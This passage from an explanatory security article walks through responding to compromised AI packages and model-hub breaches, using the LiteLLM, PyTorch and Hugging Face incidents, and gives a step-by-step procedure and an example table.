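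An intruder with enough access to storage might instead have replaced a popular model's files without creating a new commit. This would be the hardest attack to notice, and pinning might not stop it, because a pinned download still relies on the hub to return the right files. A team that checked the files against its own list of hashes would catch the change. But the forged token that OpenAI describes was for reading files, and it isn't clear that the agents could have made one for writing. They might have been able to gain full control over every model on the hub, but the published evidence doesn't establish this.

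An intruder would have had time to try some of this. Almost 58 hours passed between the first theft of production credentials and the last action that Hugging Face recovered, more than 20 times as long as LiteLLM's malicious versions were available. Much of that period fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

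### A response procedure

When news of a compromised package or model arrives, a team that may have used it can work through these steps:

1. Write down the bad versions or commit hashes and the period of exposure. If sources disagree, use the longest credible period. LiteLLM told users to check installations between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, although by PyPI's figures the quarantine began at about 13:11.
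2. Find every machine that pulled a bad version, and when. Search installed packages, download caches, lock files, container images and build logs. For a model, the cache shows the commit hash.
3. Disconnect those machines from the network and stop any automatic builds that use them. Save their disks and logs before deleting anything.
4. From a clean machine, revoke every credential that the affected machines could read, and issue new ones.
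5. Check what the old credentials did after the first possible theft. Look for unfamiliar logins, new accounts, and packages or models that the team didn't publish.
6. Compare the remaining files with hashes from before the incident or from a trustworthy list.
7. Rebuild the affected machines from clean images, clear the package caches, and pin a version that somebody has verified.

In practice the steps overlap. If a stolen key can publish software or create other credentials, responders should revoke it immediately instead of waiting for a complete list of affected machines.

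Finding the affected machines often takes the longest. `pip show` shows what is installed now, but not what a temporary build server installed yesterday. LiteLLM's notice included scripts that search GitHub and GitLab build logs for the two bad versions. The search also needs to cover indirect dependencies, since FutureSearch's engineer received LiteLLM through a plugin.

Credentials have to be replaced from a clean machine because malware on an infected one could steal the new ones too. The old credentials also have to be revoked, or attackers can keep using them. The Ultralytics attackers returned using a token that nobody had revoked.

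A hash comparison can show whether a file has changed, but a clean result for one file doesn't show that the rest of the machine is clean. PyTorch published the hash of the malicious torchtriton program. A match confirms that the program is present, but a different hash could belong to another version of the malware. LiteLLM published hashes for 20 earlier releases after comparing each with its source code, so a match shows that the package is clean.

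Here is how an invented company might apply the procedure to LiteLLM:

| Machine | What the company finds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop | An editor plugin installed 1.82.8 at 11:30 UTC | Disconnect it, replace all its credentials and rebuild it |
| Temporary build server, since deleted | The log shows 1.82.7 at 12:05 UTC | Replace every credential the build could read and inspect anything it published |
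| Kubernetes cluster | One container ran 1.82.8 | Replace the cluster's secrets, look for unfamiliar containers and rebuild its machines |
| Production server | The official image, with pinned dependencies | Confirm the image's version and leave it running |
| Test server | 1.82.6, installed the week before | Compare the package with LiteLLM's published hash |

The deleted build server is easy to overlook because there is nothing left to clean. But the credentials it held may be the most dangerous ones the company lost, particularly if an attacker can use them to publish software to customers.

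AI can help responders read through thousands of log entries faster. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident.

### When the hub is compromised

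A breach of the hub is harder to respond to because there may be no list of bad files. A team should stop downloading new models and updates until the hub explains what happened. If the team has internal copies from before the breach, its production systems can keep using them.

Next, the team should replace its Hugging Face tokens and check its repositories for commits that nobody on the team made. After the July breach, Hugging Face advised all users to replace their tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. The team should replace tokens with write access first, since they matter much more than tokens that can only read public models.

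The team should then list the models it downloaded during the breach. If it has an older copy of the same commit, the hashes should match. Without an older copy, it can look for a valid signature from the publisher or compare the files with a copy that the publisher distributes elsewhere. Downloading the model again from the same hub is a weaker test, since both copies could contain the same change.

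If the team cannot make any of these comparisons, it can keep the model out of production until the hub finishes its investigation. If the files turn out to be different and the model has already run with access to credentials, the team needs to follow the full response procedure.
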